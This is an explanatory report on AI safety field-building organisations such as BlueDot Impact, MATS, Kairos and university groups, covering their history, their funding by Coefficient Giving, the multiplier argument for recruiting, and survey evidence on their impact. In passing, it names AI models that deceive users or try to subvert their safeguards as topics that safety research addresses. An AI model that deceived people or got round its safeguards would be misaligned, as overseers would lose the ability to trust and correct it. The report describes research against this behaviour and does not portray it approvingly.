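# AI Safety Field-Building Organisations: How They Recruit and Place People, and What Is Known About Their Impact

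## What do AI safety field-building organisations do?

AI safety is work to reduce the risk of a catastrophe from advanced AI. It includes technical research, such as how to detect a model that deceives its users, and policy work. People do this work at frontier labs (the companies that build the most capable models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind), non-profits such as Redwood Research, university research groups, and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. According to *AI safety fieldbuilding* (2026), a guide from the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, the number of people working on these risks full time grew from a few dozen in 2017 to more than a thousand by 2025.

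Field-building means bringing people, skills and institutions into AI safety rather than doing the research or policy work directly. Funders also call it capacity-building. A field-builder might write a syllabus, find a supervisor for a physics graduate, run an office for visiting researchers or host a workshop for thirty students. The usual argument for funding this work is that one good organiser can bring in several researchers. However, some of those researchers might have entered the field anyway, and most of the figures on how often that happens come from the field-building organisations themselves.

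### From first contact to a job

Field-builders try to create a path, often called the talent pipeline, with four stages: first contact with the subject, structured learning, a supervised project, and a job.

People often first encounter AI safety through a university group, such as Harvard's AI Safety Student Team, where students run reading groups, talks and retreats for other students. 80,000 Hours judges that such groups can greatly increase the number of students who enter the field, but they fall apart easily when the organisers are weak. Books, videos and friends also introduce people to the field, though less systematically.

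Structured learning means a fixed syllabus and other people to discuss it with. BlueDot Impact, which began in Cambridge and is now based in San Francisco, offers free online courses of 25 to 40 hours. Students take them in cohorts, either in one intensive week or part-time over several weeks.

The standard form of supervised project is the fellowship, a programme of weeks or months, usually paid, in which a participant does research or policy work under a mentor. MATS (originally ML Alignment Theory Scholars) runs a 12-week fellowship in Berkeley and London. Each fellow gets a mentor, a research manager, a stipend of $1,250 a week and $2,000 a week of computing. The stipend and computing come to $39,000 per fellow, before housing, meals and staff. A research camp is a cheaper version in which participants work in teams and mostly supervise one another.

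At the last stage, employers decide whom to hire, but field-builders still support candidates. 80,000 Hours runs a job board and advises people one to one. BlueDot gives grants of $20,000 to $200,000 to people who want to leave a job and move into the field.

Some organisations serve people at every stage. Hubs support the AI safety community in one country or city with events, advice, introductions or office space. Constellation in Berkeley and LISA in London provide desks and event rooms, and both also put newcomers in contact with people who are hiring.

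*The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (Bergal, 2026) collects career stories that show how the stages connect. Asya Bergal is a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy until late 2025), the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety field-building. One story is about Adam Kaufman, who had thought from an early age that superintelligence would be frightening but assumed nobody would build it in his lifetime. At Harvard he joined the AI safety group's reading group, where he made most of his close friends. As language models improved, he came to see the problem as urgent. At one of the group's retreats he met Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on keeping AI systems safe even when they try to subvert their safeguards. Kaufman applied to MATS, did his fellowship at Redwood, took time off from his degree to stay, and has worked there since.

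Kaufman told Bergal that without the Harvard club he would probably have been "more depressed and confused about what I should do". He also gave some credit for his job to a conversation with Shlegeris at the retreat. The Harvard group and MATS can each fairly count him as a success, so adding their totals together could count him twice.

Other people skip stages or repeat them. Someone gave Marius Hobbhahn a copy of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in his first week of university in 2015. He studied machine learning up to a doctorate, took part in MATS in early 2023, and then founded a research organisation, Apollo Research. Catherine Brewer went from an Oxford student group through two summer fellowships to a job at Open Philanthropy. Brewer guessed that having people at Oxford who already took AI safety seriously had sped things up by perhaps six months, which is a much smaller effect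 than changing a career. Bergal chose these people and calls the selection partly cherry-picked, so although their stories are good evidence of how the path works, they can't be used to estimate how many people who start on it reach the end.

### How the programmes began

The first AI Safety Camp took place on Gran Canaria in April 2018. Linda Linsefors had gone to a conference in London the previous November to look for people to do safety research with, and left with a vague plan to rent a venue and invite people. Volunteers who found the plan through chance meetings and a Facebook group turned it into a camp. The organisers reported soon afterwards that 32 people applied, 25 got places and four of those could not come. Five teams prepared online for about six weeks and then worked for ten days in a hostel. The camp cost €11,572, or about €550 per participant, not counting what the organisers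 paid for themselves.

The camp had no teachers. The organisers wanted applicants who already thought AI safety mattered, and did not try to persuade anyone that it did. They reported that at least two participants had changed their career plans towards AI safety, and that many of the others had already made up their minds or were already junior researchers. Most of the organisers were too exhausted to lead a second camp, so some of the participants took over.

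Field-building in Cambridge began with people who knew much less. In *Jamie Bernardi since St John's*, Bernardi recalls taking four years to reach the front of the field and seeing that others needed a faster way in. In 2021 he began running courses called AI Safety Fundamentals, intending to continue his research alongside them, but demand grew too quickly. He and his co-founders set up BlueDot Impact in August 2022 with a seed grant from a foundation. BlueDot Impact's *About us* reports 400 participants in the first course that year, 900 people trained in 2023 and 3,500 in 2024. The total has since passed 10,000.

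MATS began in late 2021, when a group of Stanford students ran it part-time. Open Philanthropy gave $195,000 at the start and, according to its grant page *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative SERI MATS Program*, another $1,008,127 for the second cohort. About 631 researchers have taken part in the programme.

In these years many people came to AI safety through effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Bergal's impression is that this was the usual route until about 2023 and that newcomers now more often come to AI safety directly.

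Organisations founded over the next few years mostly connected or supported existing groups. Researchers and organisers from several countries launched the European Network for AI Safety (ENAIS) in April 2023, complaining that Europe's AI safety groups had little contact with one another. Its volunteer board offered a member database and a map of who worked where, to help researchers find collaborators in other cities. The founders also hoped to put researchers in touch with officials working on the EU's AI Act.

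Kairos followed in mid-2024, and that October it announced that it had taken over two programmes. SPAR pairs beginners with research mentors who work with them remotely. The other programme, recently spun off from the Centre for Effective Altruism, supports organisers of university groups. In 2025 Open Philanthropy closed its fund for university groups and handed most AI safety groups over to Kairos, reasoning that organisers needed more active help than a grantmaker could give.

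Frontier labs have since begun to run fellowships too. Since early 2025, Anthropic has taken more than 200 fellows for four months each to work on questions that its researchers propose, and has hired over a third of them. OpenAI (2026) announced a similar scheme in April 2026, with a first round from September to the following February. Its fellows get a stipend and computing credits but no access to the company's internal systems, and those who want a desk in Berkeley work at Constellation. Lab fellowships are therefore partly field-building and partly recruitment. 80,000 Hours reports an estimate by Kairos and Constellation that about 2,000 people will train as AI safety research fellows in 2026, compared with the 21 participants at the camp on Gran Canaria.

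### Who pays

Participants pay little or nothing, and fellows usually get a stipend, so these organisations rely on donors. Most of the money comes from Coefficient Giving, whose funds come mainly from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz through their foundation, Good Ventures. Coefficient's capacity-building team has 11 staff and gave away over $150 million in 2025, mostly for work on AI. The team funds at least one organisation at every stage described above, and Bergal's list of its grantees includes university groups, BlueDot, MATS, Constellation and 80,000 Hours.

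Field-building is one part of a larger, fast-growing budget. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical safety, security and field-building combined in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. The *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026) compares the main donors using rough estimates of their funding for AI safety as a whole. Its estimate for Coefficient differs from Coefficient's own figure because the two cover different sets of grants.

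| Funder | Source of the money | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Mainly Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz | $400M | $1B |
| Longview Philanthropy | Mainly donors whom it advises | $60M | $350M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Jaan Tallinn | $35M | $30M |
| Macroscopic | A Swiss non-profit that also invests | $30M | $100M |
| Schmidt Sciences | Eric and Wendy Schmidt | $10M | $20M |
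| OpenAI Foundation | A non-profit with a large stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250M |

When the bulletin's smaller funders are included, Coefficient accounts for more than 70% of the 2025 total and about 56% of the bulletin's forecast for 2026.

Kairos is the largest recent example in field-building. In 2026 it announced $50 million from Coefficient for two years, one of the biggest commitments Coefficient has made to this kind of work. Kairos had grown from three staff in January 2026 to 12 by the time of the announcement, and was aiming for 18 by the end of the year. The money will pay for more university groups, a larger SPAR, a team to run workshops, an incubator for new non-profits, and Talent Commons, a shared database in which employers and programmes can look up promising people. In the announcement, Kairos thanked Coefficient's team for "substantially shaping the strategy" behind these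 plans.

A grant of $25 million a year is more than Schmidt Sciences gave to all AI safety work in 2025 and close to Macroscopic's total giving. If Coefficient had withdrawn, no other funder could have replaced it, based on the 2025 figures, without dropping much of what it already supported. On a smaller scale, one funder's decision to close the university fund changed where most student groups apply for money and how they receive it. Kairos kept the amounts similar, but groups without their own legal entity now pay expenses with a capped spending card instead of receiving a transfer to an organiser's bank account. Nobody seems to have been worse off, though the groups had little say in the change.

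Lewars (2026), in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, argues that this degree of dependence is dangerous. A single programme officer can virtually decide whether a grantee survives, and a scandal or financial loss at the main funder would hit everyone at once, as the collapse of the smaller FTX Foundation did in 2022. Lewars also describes strategy meetings in which organisations asked "what will Coefficient Giving think of that?" He advises major donors and runs a fund, and declares the conflict of interest. He acknowledges the main counterargument, that a harmful project needs only one enthusiastic backer, so each additional funder makes such a project more likely to be funded. In response, he proposes having a handful of large funders who share information with each other.

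Coefficient Giving accepts much of this diagnosis. In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), it acknowledges that funding is concentrated in Coefficient and that other funders could correct its blind spots. For example, it was slow to act on the view that technical safety research had become more worth funding, and was still catching up when the piece was published. Good Ventures also declines some grants that Coefficient considers outstanding, and may not support some conservative policy groups. Many of Coefficient's leading grantees want only a minority of their income from any one source. A few organisations do have several funders. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the backers of FAR.AI, a research non-profit that also runs field-building events.

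More donors are probably coming, and many of them will have made their money from AI. Lewars thinks that only the OpenAI Foundation, the trust that helps govern Anthropic and the co-founders of the AI companies have the resources to match Good Ventures. New donors would make any single grant easier to replace, but they would also leave field-builders relying on money tied to the success of the companies whose systems their graduates are supposed to make safe.

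Dependence on one funder affects the evidence on field-building as well as the budgets. 80,000 Hours supports its argument that field-building works by citing a survey from Coefficient, which funds it. Bergal, whose team conducted the survey, also commented on drafts of the 80,000 Hours guide. Both organisations disclose these links, and Bergal warns that people answering a funder's questions may have had that funder's projects in mind.

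## Why pay people to recruit others instead of doing the research?

Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team funds recruitment and training, but it could spend that money on researchers' salaries. Bergal defends the choice with what people in the field often call the multiplier argument.

A researcher could almost double their lifetime impact by spending a few weeks persuading an equally able friend to make a career in AI safety, if the friend would not have done so otherwise. The field would lose a few weeks of research and gain a whole career. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Bergal calls this the "naive case" and says that it depends on how good the recruiter's own work would have been and how easy it is to persuade people of similar talent.

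Most field-builders run programmes instead of persuading one friend, so for them the argument becomes a product:

*Value added = people reached × share counterfactually converted × value of each relative to the recruiter × remaining useful years*

The formula gives the years of work gained through recruiting, counted in years as good as the recruiter's own, so they can be compared with the years of direct work the recruiter gave up. A counterfactual conversion is a move into AI safety that would not have happened without the programme, so people who would have come anyway are not counted. The inputs below are invented to show how they affect the result.

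| Illustrative input | Argument succeeds | Argument fails |
|---|---|---|
| People reached | 40 | 40 |
| Share counterfactually converted | 5% | 5% |
| Value relative to the recruiter | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Remaining useful years | 10 | 0.5 |
| **Years of work gained** | **12** | **0.6** |
| Years of direct work given up | 1 | 1 |

In the first case, a researcher takes a year off to run a course for 40 students. Two of them enter the field because of it, and each does work worth 0.6 of the researcher's for ten years. Together they do the equivalent of 12 years of the researcher's work. In the second case, AI takes over the research three years from now. The students need two and a half years of training, so each has only six months to contribute. Together they do the equivalent of 0.6 years of the researcher's work, which is less than the year the researcher gave up.

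Some programmes mainly help people enter the field sooner than they otherwise would have. Julian Hazell, who works on AI policy at Coefficient, told Bergal that he would probably have found his way into the field anyway, but that a grant and a fellowship made him useful much faster. This can still justify a programme. If the course brought forward eight of the 40 careers by six months each, it would gain 40 × 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 2.4 years in exchange for the one year given up.

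The formula omits stipends, which are expensive, and the research time that mentors give up in addition to the organisers' own. It also assigns no value to what the recruit would otherwise have done, which is a serious omission when the recruit is a good doctor.

### Can programmes change careers at all?

Bergal argues that career choices can be reliably influenced, even if they seem chaotic. The main evidence is a survey Coefficient ran in 2023 of 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. When naming the four biggest influences on their careers, 60% included a programme or organisation that Bergal's team was funding.

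That is decent evidence that field-building reaches many of the people who end up in the field. It is little help in estimating what share of participants joined the field because of a programme, since Coefficient mostly surveyed people who were already in the field or close to it. A student who attended a reading group and then became a lawyer would not have been in the sample. Some respondents might also have entered the field without the programmes they listed as major influences. A programme could therefore appear on many of these lists and still have converted very few of its participants.

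### Arb's model of a field

The multiplier argument compares a recruit with the recruiter. Arb Research, which the organisers of AI Safety Camp commissioned to assess the camp, wanted to know what a recruit is worth to the field as a whole. It adapted a model that economists use to explain growth:

*Field productivity = number of researchers × researcher effort × researcher productivity × researcher allocation*

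Effort covers things like hours worked per week. Productivity is the quality of the work a researcher produces in a given time, and training can raise it. Allocation measures how well the field matches researchers to projects, usually on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is a perfect match.

A camp could plausibly improve all four by training new people, inspiring them to work longer hours, teaching them good research habits and showing funders which of them are good. Arb decided to count only new researchers, partly because a short camp probably can't change the other factors for long and partly because they are hard to measure. Its third reason was that, in theory, only the number of researchers can grow without limit, because a day has a fixed number of working hours, a researcher's productivity has some maximum, and allocation can't exceed 1. Arb took this point from the economist Chad Jones,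 who argues that growth from better education and better allocation must eventually run out, but growth from a rising population need not.

This argument for recruiting is good for the long run, but many AI safety donors are worried about the next few years. If the field's allocation score were 0.4, perfect matching would multiply its output by 2.5 without any new recruits. The factors also affect one another, since supervising a hundred beginners leaves senior researchers less time for their own work. The supposed ceiling on productivity looks less certain now that researchers can hand work to AI agents. Counting new researchers makes sense for a cheap introductory camp, but less so for a fellowship, because many fellows have already decided to enter the field and may mainly gain skill or a better job.

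Arb noted that the count assumes that more safety research is good, that the camp does no harm, and that established researchers gain nothing from it. Arb was also unsure whether the field was short of researchers. Many open questions had no funded researchers working on them, which could mean too few researchers or too little money.

Arb compared paying an existing researcher about $80,000 for a year with spending about half that to create a new one. If a university, company or government then pays the new researcher's salary, the funder gets all the later research at no further cost. If the same funder has to pay the salary, the benefit is only the difference between the new researcher's project and the next-best project it could have supported. Arb tentatively leaned towards creating new researchers.

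Money has become easier to find since then. One commenter on Bergal's post expected large donations from people who had made money at Anthropic, and argued that good people and projects to fund would then be in short supply. That favours field-building, though not necessarily training more researchers. Kairos now thinks generalists are scarcer than researchers.

### What the recruiter gives up

Bergal's boldest claim is that many of the marginal hires at organisations such as Apollo, Redwood, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic's safety teams could found or help to lead a field-building organisation, and would have more impact if they did. A marginal hire is roughly the last person an employer took on, whose absence would affect it least. The claim can hold even if research is important, as long as one more researcher at a large organisation adds less than one more founder elsewhere.

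Bergal has no rigorous way to compare the two and offers the claim as an intuition, based partly on experience. In 2021 Bergal split the working week between technical grants and capacity-building, then moved to capacity-building full time, believing it did several times as much good, perhaps ten times. Bergal thinks the opportunities in technical grantmaking have improved significantly since.

Bergal put the claim to Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood. He replied that he didn't know how many of these people could do it, but that any who could should strongly consider it. He thought that MATS and Redwood represented two philosophies of how to get more safety research done, and that MATS looked "at the very least competitive". This is a notable concession from the head of a research organisation, although Bergal had gathered such comments to show that others shared the post's view.

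Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, agreed that people undervalue field-building, but he emphasised that working researchers should spend more of their time on it, because he thinks the two kinds of work complement each other. This seems to be mentoring's main advantage over leaving research altogether. A researcher who mentors a beginner one afternoon a week loses a tenth of their working time and still knows what the current problems are. Because the researcher gives up less research time, the multiplier argument needs a much smaller gain to hold.

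A commenter suggested a more ordinary reason why few people switch to field-building: it doesn't feel like a real career. The commenter proposed that Coefficient promise selected people a monthly stipend for up to five years if their project failed and they couldn't find another decent job. The commenter expected this to cost little because most of them would find work within months.

### Do a few people account for most of the value?

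The table gave every recruit the same value, 0.6. Kairos instead assumes that returns to talent are "heavy-tailed", meaning that a few people account for most of the total. One participant who founds an organisation may well matter more than dozens who take junior jobs. Marius Hobbhahn, a founder of Apollo Research, is an example. He told Bergal that Apollo "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS", where he had time to develop a research agenda and met people who became Apollo's first staff.

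This makes the average misleading. Suppose a programme converts 100 people, of whom 99 are each worth a tenth of the recruiter and one is worth fifty recruiters. The average is still about 0.6, but that one person supplies 83% of the value. If that person would have entered the field anyway, the average for the others is 0.1, and the 12-year gain in the first column of the table shrinks to two years.

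So the argument works only if programmes change the paths of exceptional people in particular, and it isn't obvious that they do. People with unusual drive may least need a reading group. But in another of Bergal's hand-picked stories, Neel Nanda, now a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind, said he had been fairly sure of going into finance and had thought AI safety "kind of weird and vague". A careers call with 80,000 Hours persuaded him that he didn't need to be certain about AI safety before trying it, and put him in touch with people in the field. He later came close to accepting a job at the trading firm Jane Street.

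How a heavy tail should affect a programme's design depends on whether organisers can recognise exceptional people early. If they can, they should run small programmes and spend heavily on each participant. Otherwise, a cheap programme with thousands of participants is more likely to include someone exceptional.

A few recruits may also do outsized harm. Bergal writes that field-building can empower people who make the field worse, and counts the actions of Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, as a substantial negative. Bergal's best guess is that the good has outweighed the harm, but this is an overall judgement, and the post contains no calculation to support it.

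### Is there time?

When Kairos began in 2024, it worried that early-career people would not become useful before powerful AI arrived. At the time, it estimated that its most promising participants took one to three years to have an impact. In 2026 it lowered that estimate to five to nine months, which is one of its reasons for putting more money into university groups.

The new figure covers a select minority, which Kairos says might be the top 10% of participants in SPAR, its remote research programme, and the top 30% in Pathfinder, its programme for university groups. Its staff noticed that many of these people had recently been moving into AI safety unusually fast. Some had dropped out of university, and others had left well-paid jobs to train. Kairos thinks the main cause is a stronger sense of urgency.

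If recruits became useful after five to nine months, recruiting would be worthwhile even in the table's failing example. With AI three years away, each recruit would have more than two useful years, and recruiting would add about three years of work for the one year given up.

But the estimate is uncertain. Kairos didn't give a sample size or define when impact begins, and people can enter the field quickly without achieving anything there. The estimate will also be too short unless Kairos corrected for recent participants who haven't found roles yet. Among people who joined a programme nine months ago, for example, the data can only include roles found within nine months. Some people probably do now move very fast, but the figure should not be applied to the average student in a reading group.

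Bergal's experience is similar to Kairos's. In a reply on the discussion site LessWrong, Bergal wrote that people, including some university students, often go from first getting involved to doing useful work in under a year. Bergal conceded that short AI timelines weaken the case for working with high-school students, but another commenter said that even high-school students sometimes start doing useful work within a year.

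One commenter, who expects AI to outperform top human experts in 2028, argued that perhaps half of the people who start on AI safety in the next year will never catch up with AI systems at research, because the systems will improve faster than they do. The commenter would already give less priority to the early stages of the pipeline. Someone replied that recruits can use the same systems to improve themselves, and that nobody needs five years of research experience to contribute. The first commenter agreed about the five years, but thought that people without some minimum understanding of the field would soon have nothing to add, since an AI agent could manage other agents just as well.

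If that is right, a few months of training may get someone a job without making them useful for long. The objector accepted that the argument applies much less to policy and communications.

### Does more alignment research help?

The person who answered that objection disagreed with it more radically, claiming that very little of the impact of people in AI safety comes from their research. Asked to explain, the commenter said that most current alignment work is useless, as is most work in any field. The commenter therefore thought one more technical researcher was unlikely to make much difference, although a few neglected lines of research deserved considerable investment.

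This commenter would put the effort into helping people understand AI, what is at stake and how the world might reduce the risk. The other priority was building tools or deploying AI systems that could help end the most dangerous period, for example by making it easier for governments or companies to coordinate. A field-builder who agreed would still recruit, but would look for writers, policy people and toolmakers, so Arb's count of new researchers would be the wrong measure of their work.

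The first commenter objected that people who can't contribute to research have trouble finding mentors and collaborators, and so get fewer chances to do anything else. The reply was that recruitment will hopefully produce few new employees for the AI labs, and that this is "a plus not a minus". The two disagreed about what counts as a successful placement, and better career data won't settle that disagreement.

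Another complaint was about whom field-builders recruit. One commenter had met dozens of people who seemed to be under pressure to work on AI whatever their skills, and could not see why someone with ten years' experience of feeding the homeless should change course. Others replied that the field needs operations staff, managers and communicators as well as researchers, and that many able people stay out because they underrate themselves. One said that two doctors with strong public health backgrounds now do exceptional work on AI risk. These replies explain why an experienced person might be useful in AI safety, but they don't show that the person would be more useful there than in their old job. A fair version of the formula would subtract the value of that job.

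### Could field-building make things worse?

Training people in AI also equips them for capabilities work, which makes AI systems more powerful. Some participants take such jobs, and one commenter worried that this brings dangerous AI closer. The usual answer is that safety is the smaller field, so each person added to it counts for more. Another commenter illustrated this with invented numbers. If there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and a programme adds 500 people to each group, the ratio improves from 10:1 to 7:1.

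The arithmetic is right, but it only helps if the danger depends on the ratio of safety to capabilities researchers. If it depends on how soon someone builds a dangerous system, 500 more people building it could do harm that 500 more safety researchers don't undo. A commenter who referred to MATS participants as "our alumni" guessed that one typical new safety researcher offsets about 100 new capabilities researchers, or possibly ten, and noted that MATS alumni in safety jobs outnumber those in capabilities jobs by eight to one. On either guess MATS does far more good than harm, but that conclusion depends almost entirely on the guess.

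Safety research might itself speed up AI development. One commenter replied that making today's models reliable also makes them more useful, which helps companies advance, but may do nothing to solve the problem of controlling systems far more intelligent than people. If so, even a graduate with "safety" in their job title could have a negative value in the formula. The commenter no longer believed the most extreme version of this argument.

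The broadest criticism in the discussion came from a commenter who argued that earlier efforts to build a community around catastrophic risk had, loosely speaking, led to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If those companies count as results of field-building, the commenter argued, it has probably done much more harm than good so far. Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong, found this conclusion plausible but not obvious, because anyone who blames field-building for the labs should also credit it with the whole movement that worried about these risks early and that people now consult about what to do.

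Bergal agreed, and doubted that the labs' early start had lost the world much useful time. Bergal thought that without the movement, the world would have faced the same risks with less understanding and less time to prepare. Nobody can check either account, because both depend on what would have happened otherwise. Bergal also argued that so much money and talent now flows into AI for commercial reasons that a training programme can hardly speed it up by much, whatever earlier programmes did. This argument is more useful to a donor today.

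Habryka's deeper worry was that some field-building is predictably very good and some very bad, and that the bad kind undermines what the good kind achieved. Habryka suggested a rough test based on where a programme sends people. The bad kind mostly sends them where the incentives favour building more powerful AI or gaining personal power, while the good kind sends them where their main incentive is to help others form accurate beliefs about what is happening. By that test, a fellowship that places most of its graduates at frontier labs could be harmful even if they all joined safety teams.

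## Do reading groups and introductory courses change careers?

The invented examples for the multiplier argument assumed that a course brings in one student in twenty who would not have entered AI safety otherwise. There are two kinds of evidence about the real share for student groups and introductory courses. The main funder has twice surveyed people in or near the field about what influenced them, and BlueDot checked what everyone it had accepted onto one course was doing two years later.

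### A term in a university group

In 2020 the only regular AI safety activity in Cambridge was a group whose members read a paper or blog post and met to discuss it. EA Cambridge, the local effective altruism group where BlueDot's founders then worked, concluded that this format helped hardly anyone. Newcomers lacked the background and soon stopped coming. Regular members had large gaps in their knowledge, and the most expert learned little from the rest.

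Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, offered to write a syllabus that people could follow in order. Ten leaders of AI safety groups tried it in early 2021, partly so that they could teach it later. That summer, EA Cambridge ran it online for 168 of about 260 applicants. The organisers estimated how much each person knew about AI safety and machine learning, then put people of a similar level into groups of about five with a facilitator. Each week for seven weeks, participants read for about two hours and discussed the reading for an hour and a half. They could then spend about ten hours on a small project.

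In early 2024, BlueDot Impact estimated that over 100 local groups were running their own courses from its syllabuses.

The reading course is only part of what a group does, as two Harvard stories in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* illustrate. Gabriel Wu received a copy of *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book on threats to humanity's survival, when he arrived as a first-year student. He joined seven to ten students who met weekly in a dining hall to discuss such threats. Older students kept reminding him to apply for things, including a bootcamp on interpretability, the study of how a neural network's internal workings produce its answers. At the bootcamp he met people from Constellation, the Berkeley research centre. He became director of Harvard's AI safety group when the older students graduated, and now works on alignment at OpenAI. Wu thought the older students' attention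 had mattered a good deal, because "it really felt like they believed in me".

Max Nadeau had decided at school that human-level AI would arrive in his lifetime, but he did not know anyone was working on making it safe. People he met through Harvard's AI safety community got him invited to a small retreat in California. Another guest offered him a job as a teaching assistant at Redwood Research's machine learning bootcamp and gave him three weeks to learn the material. He stayed for six weeks instead of the three days he had expected, which led to an internship and then a job at Coefficient Giving. Nadeau called the retreat "extremely random" and said it had greatly accelerated his career. He credited the Harvard community with the larger contribution of showing him that the field existed.

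In both stories, reading and discussion got someone interested, and they then found a place through an introduction to a working researcher or an employer. Kairos has come to a similar view. It now runs short workshops for about 30 people at a time, which it considers the best way to get people who have already heard the arguments into full-time work. It expected to hold six between June and November 2026.

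### What Pathfinder gives organisers

Student groups lose their leaders to graduation, so new organisers regularly have to learn the job. Kairos first supported organisers at over 35 universities through a mentorship scheme lasting three weeks or more. In 2025 it combined that scheme with the grants it was taking over from Open Philanthropy to form Pathfinder.

Kairos gives each group $500 to start with, according to its *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship*. The organisers then draft a budget with a mentor's help, and Kairos uses it to set longer-term funding. Some graduate students also get a stipend for the time they spend on the group. The mentors have run university groups, typically for at least a year. In *Pathfinder Fellowship*, Kairos asks them for three weekly hour-long calls, then less frequent ones for as long as the organiser wants. Kairos also provides workshops, introductions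 to other organisers and a library of several dozen articles on running a group.

Pathfinder has grown from 15 organisers a semester to over 100. Some of them presumably came with the groups that Open Philanthropy handed over, so the increase overstates how much new activity there is. A group with more organisers also does not necessarily reach more students. Kairos is now hiring a team to work only on groups. It wants to start new groups at top universities, set up residences where organisers can learn from other groups, and pay regional organisers to look after several groups each.

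### How BlueDot's courses run

BlueDot Impact offers much the same experience to people who have no group nearby or have a job. For each session, about eight participants read for two to three hours and then meet on video for two hours with a facilitator. Most begin with AGI Strategy, a 25-hour course on artificial general intelligence (AI that could do most of the work people do), who is building it and what could go wrong. They can then take courses on technical safety, governance and biosecurity, and a 30-hour course in which they do a technical project with weekly advice from an expert.

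A guide by one of BlueDot Impact's facilitators describes how he runs sessions. Two days before each one, he reminds everyone to prepare and asks which exercise each person has chosen, so that they don't all prepare the same one. Before the call, participants write in a shared document what they learned and what they still don't understand. When someone has talked for a minute or two, he raises a virtual hand to signal that they should finish. He used to let people who hadn't done the reading sit and listen, but they often came unprepared again the next week, so he now asks them to rebook.

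*Why not just send people to Bluedot* argues that student groups have reason to teach their own course even if BlueDot teaches a good one for free. Someone who comes along with a friend will give the group the benefit of the doubt if its sessions are less professional. An experienced professional is probably better off with BlueDot than with a course taught by students.

BlueDot has become more selective. It offered places to 342 of the 450 applicants for its 2022 course. In April 2026, it reported rejecting more than half of applicants for AGI Strategy and about 75% of applicants for the governance course (BlueDot Impact, 2026). Many governance applicants wanted help with corporate compliance or an introduction to AI ethics, which the course does not cover. Among the rest, BlueDot looks for people who have already started doing something, such as writing, building or applying for jobs, and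 gives less weight to an impressive CV.

BlueDot Impact has also moved beyond courses. With only five staff, it ran AGI Strategy alongside a $1 million fund and attracted 15 founders who had each raised at least $1 million for earlier ventures. It did this because, according to its *Startup studio*, about 2,000 people were working full time on AI safety and BlueDot believed the world would need 100,000 by 2030. It invited a few of the founders to spend a week in person working on their ideas. BlueDot's *Context Week* describes an experiment in August and September 2026 that brought 24 people to Berkeley for four days of reading, debate and career planning. An eight-week residential fellowship in San Francisco will start in February 2027, with free flights, housing and food for participants, according to BlueDot's *Programs*.

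BlueDot Impact's grants were small at first. By April 2026 it had made 77 "rapid grants" worth just over $50,000 in total, mostly a few hundred dollars each for computing. Some went to local organisers, including $4,800 for meetups across Poland and $4,200 to run BlueDot's project course in Buenos Aires. BlueDot used to teach many people cheaply, and it now also gives large sums to a few. By November, it put its grants of all kinds at $12.6 million.

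### What people in the field credit

The funder ran its first survey in late 2020. According to Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways*, the team invited people whom it or its advisers knew and expected to do a lot of good. Most of the 217 respondents were doing or considering "longtermist" work, which aims to improve the long-run future, including by reducing the risks from AI. The team had thought that a handful of efforts might turn out to have over a hundred times as much influence as the others, but the answers showed a much more even spread.

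Respondents named 66 local and university groups, and Rose (2021), in *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020*, calculated that university groups accounted for about 65–75% of the total influence of all groups. The groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard alone accounted for roughly 40–55%. These were mostly effective altruism groups, since few dedicated AI safety groups existed yet. Quite a few respondents had founded or run the group they credited, so they partly valued the experience of organising.

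The second survey was the one from 2023 in which 60% of respondents named something that Bergal's team was funding. The respondents included staff at AI companies and at technical, policy and field-building organisations, along with people early in their careers who seemed promising. They had no menu to choose from when they listed their four main influences, and could write "my partner" if they liked. The team then sorted the answers by hand. The main categories and a few of the smaller ones were:

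| Influence | Respondents who named it | Share of 329 |
|---|---|---|
| A university group | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Writing by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early advocate of AI safety | 37 | 11% |
| Lightcone, including LessWrong | 15 | 5% |
| Redwood Research | 9 | 3% |
| MATS | 6 | 2% |
| BlueDot's course, taken online | 5 | 2% |

The figures for MATS and BlueDot are low partly because the survey mostly captured influences from 2020 to 2022, when both were new. Some people who credited a university group may have studied the same syllabus there.

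Bergal warns that the team found respondents ad hoc, partly through field-building organisations. That would inflate the 60% figure, as would the funder's name on the survey. The team tries to correct for some of this when it uses the data internally.

The survey's main problem is that it includes only people who entered the field, which a larger and more representative sample would not fix. If the 82 respondents who named a university group were the only members of such groups ever to enter the field, the survey answers would be the same whether the groups had 1,000 members in total, of whom 8% entered, or 20,000, of whom 0.4% did.

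Rose acknowledged this about the 2020 survey, describing its results as mainly "data about success stories". The survey collected very little information about people who started pursuing this work and then gave it up, and people whom a group had put off completely would not have been invited.

### Complaints about how groups recruit

If a group drives people away, its organisers may never hear why. Bergal says field-building can do this kind of harm by misrepresenting the main ideas to a wide audience or by alienating people who would otherwise have been sympathetic. Neither would show up in a survey of those who stayed. In the 2020 survey, even people who had stayed reported negative experiences more often with groups and organisations linked to the rationalist community (which grew up around Yudkowsky's writing) than with others.

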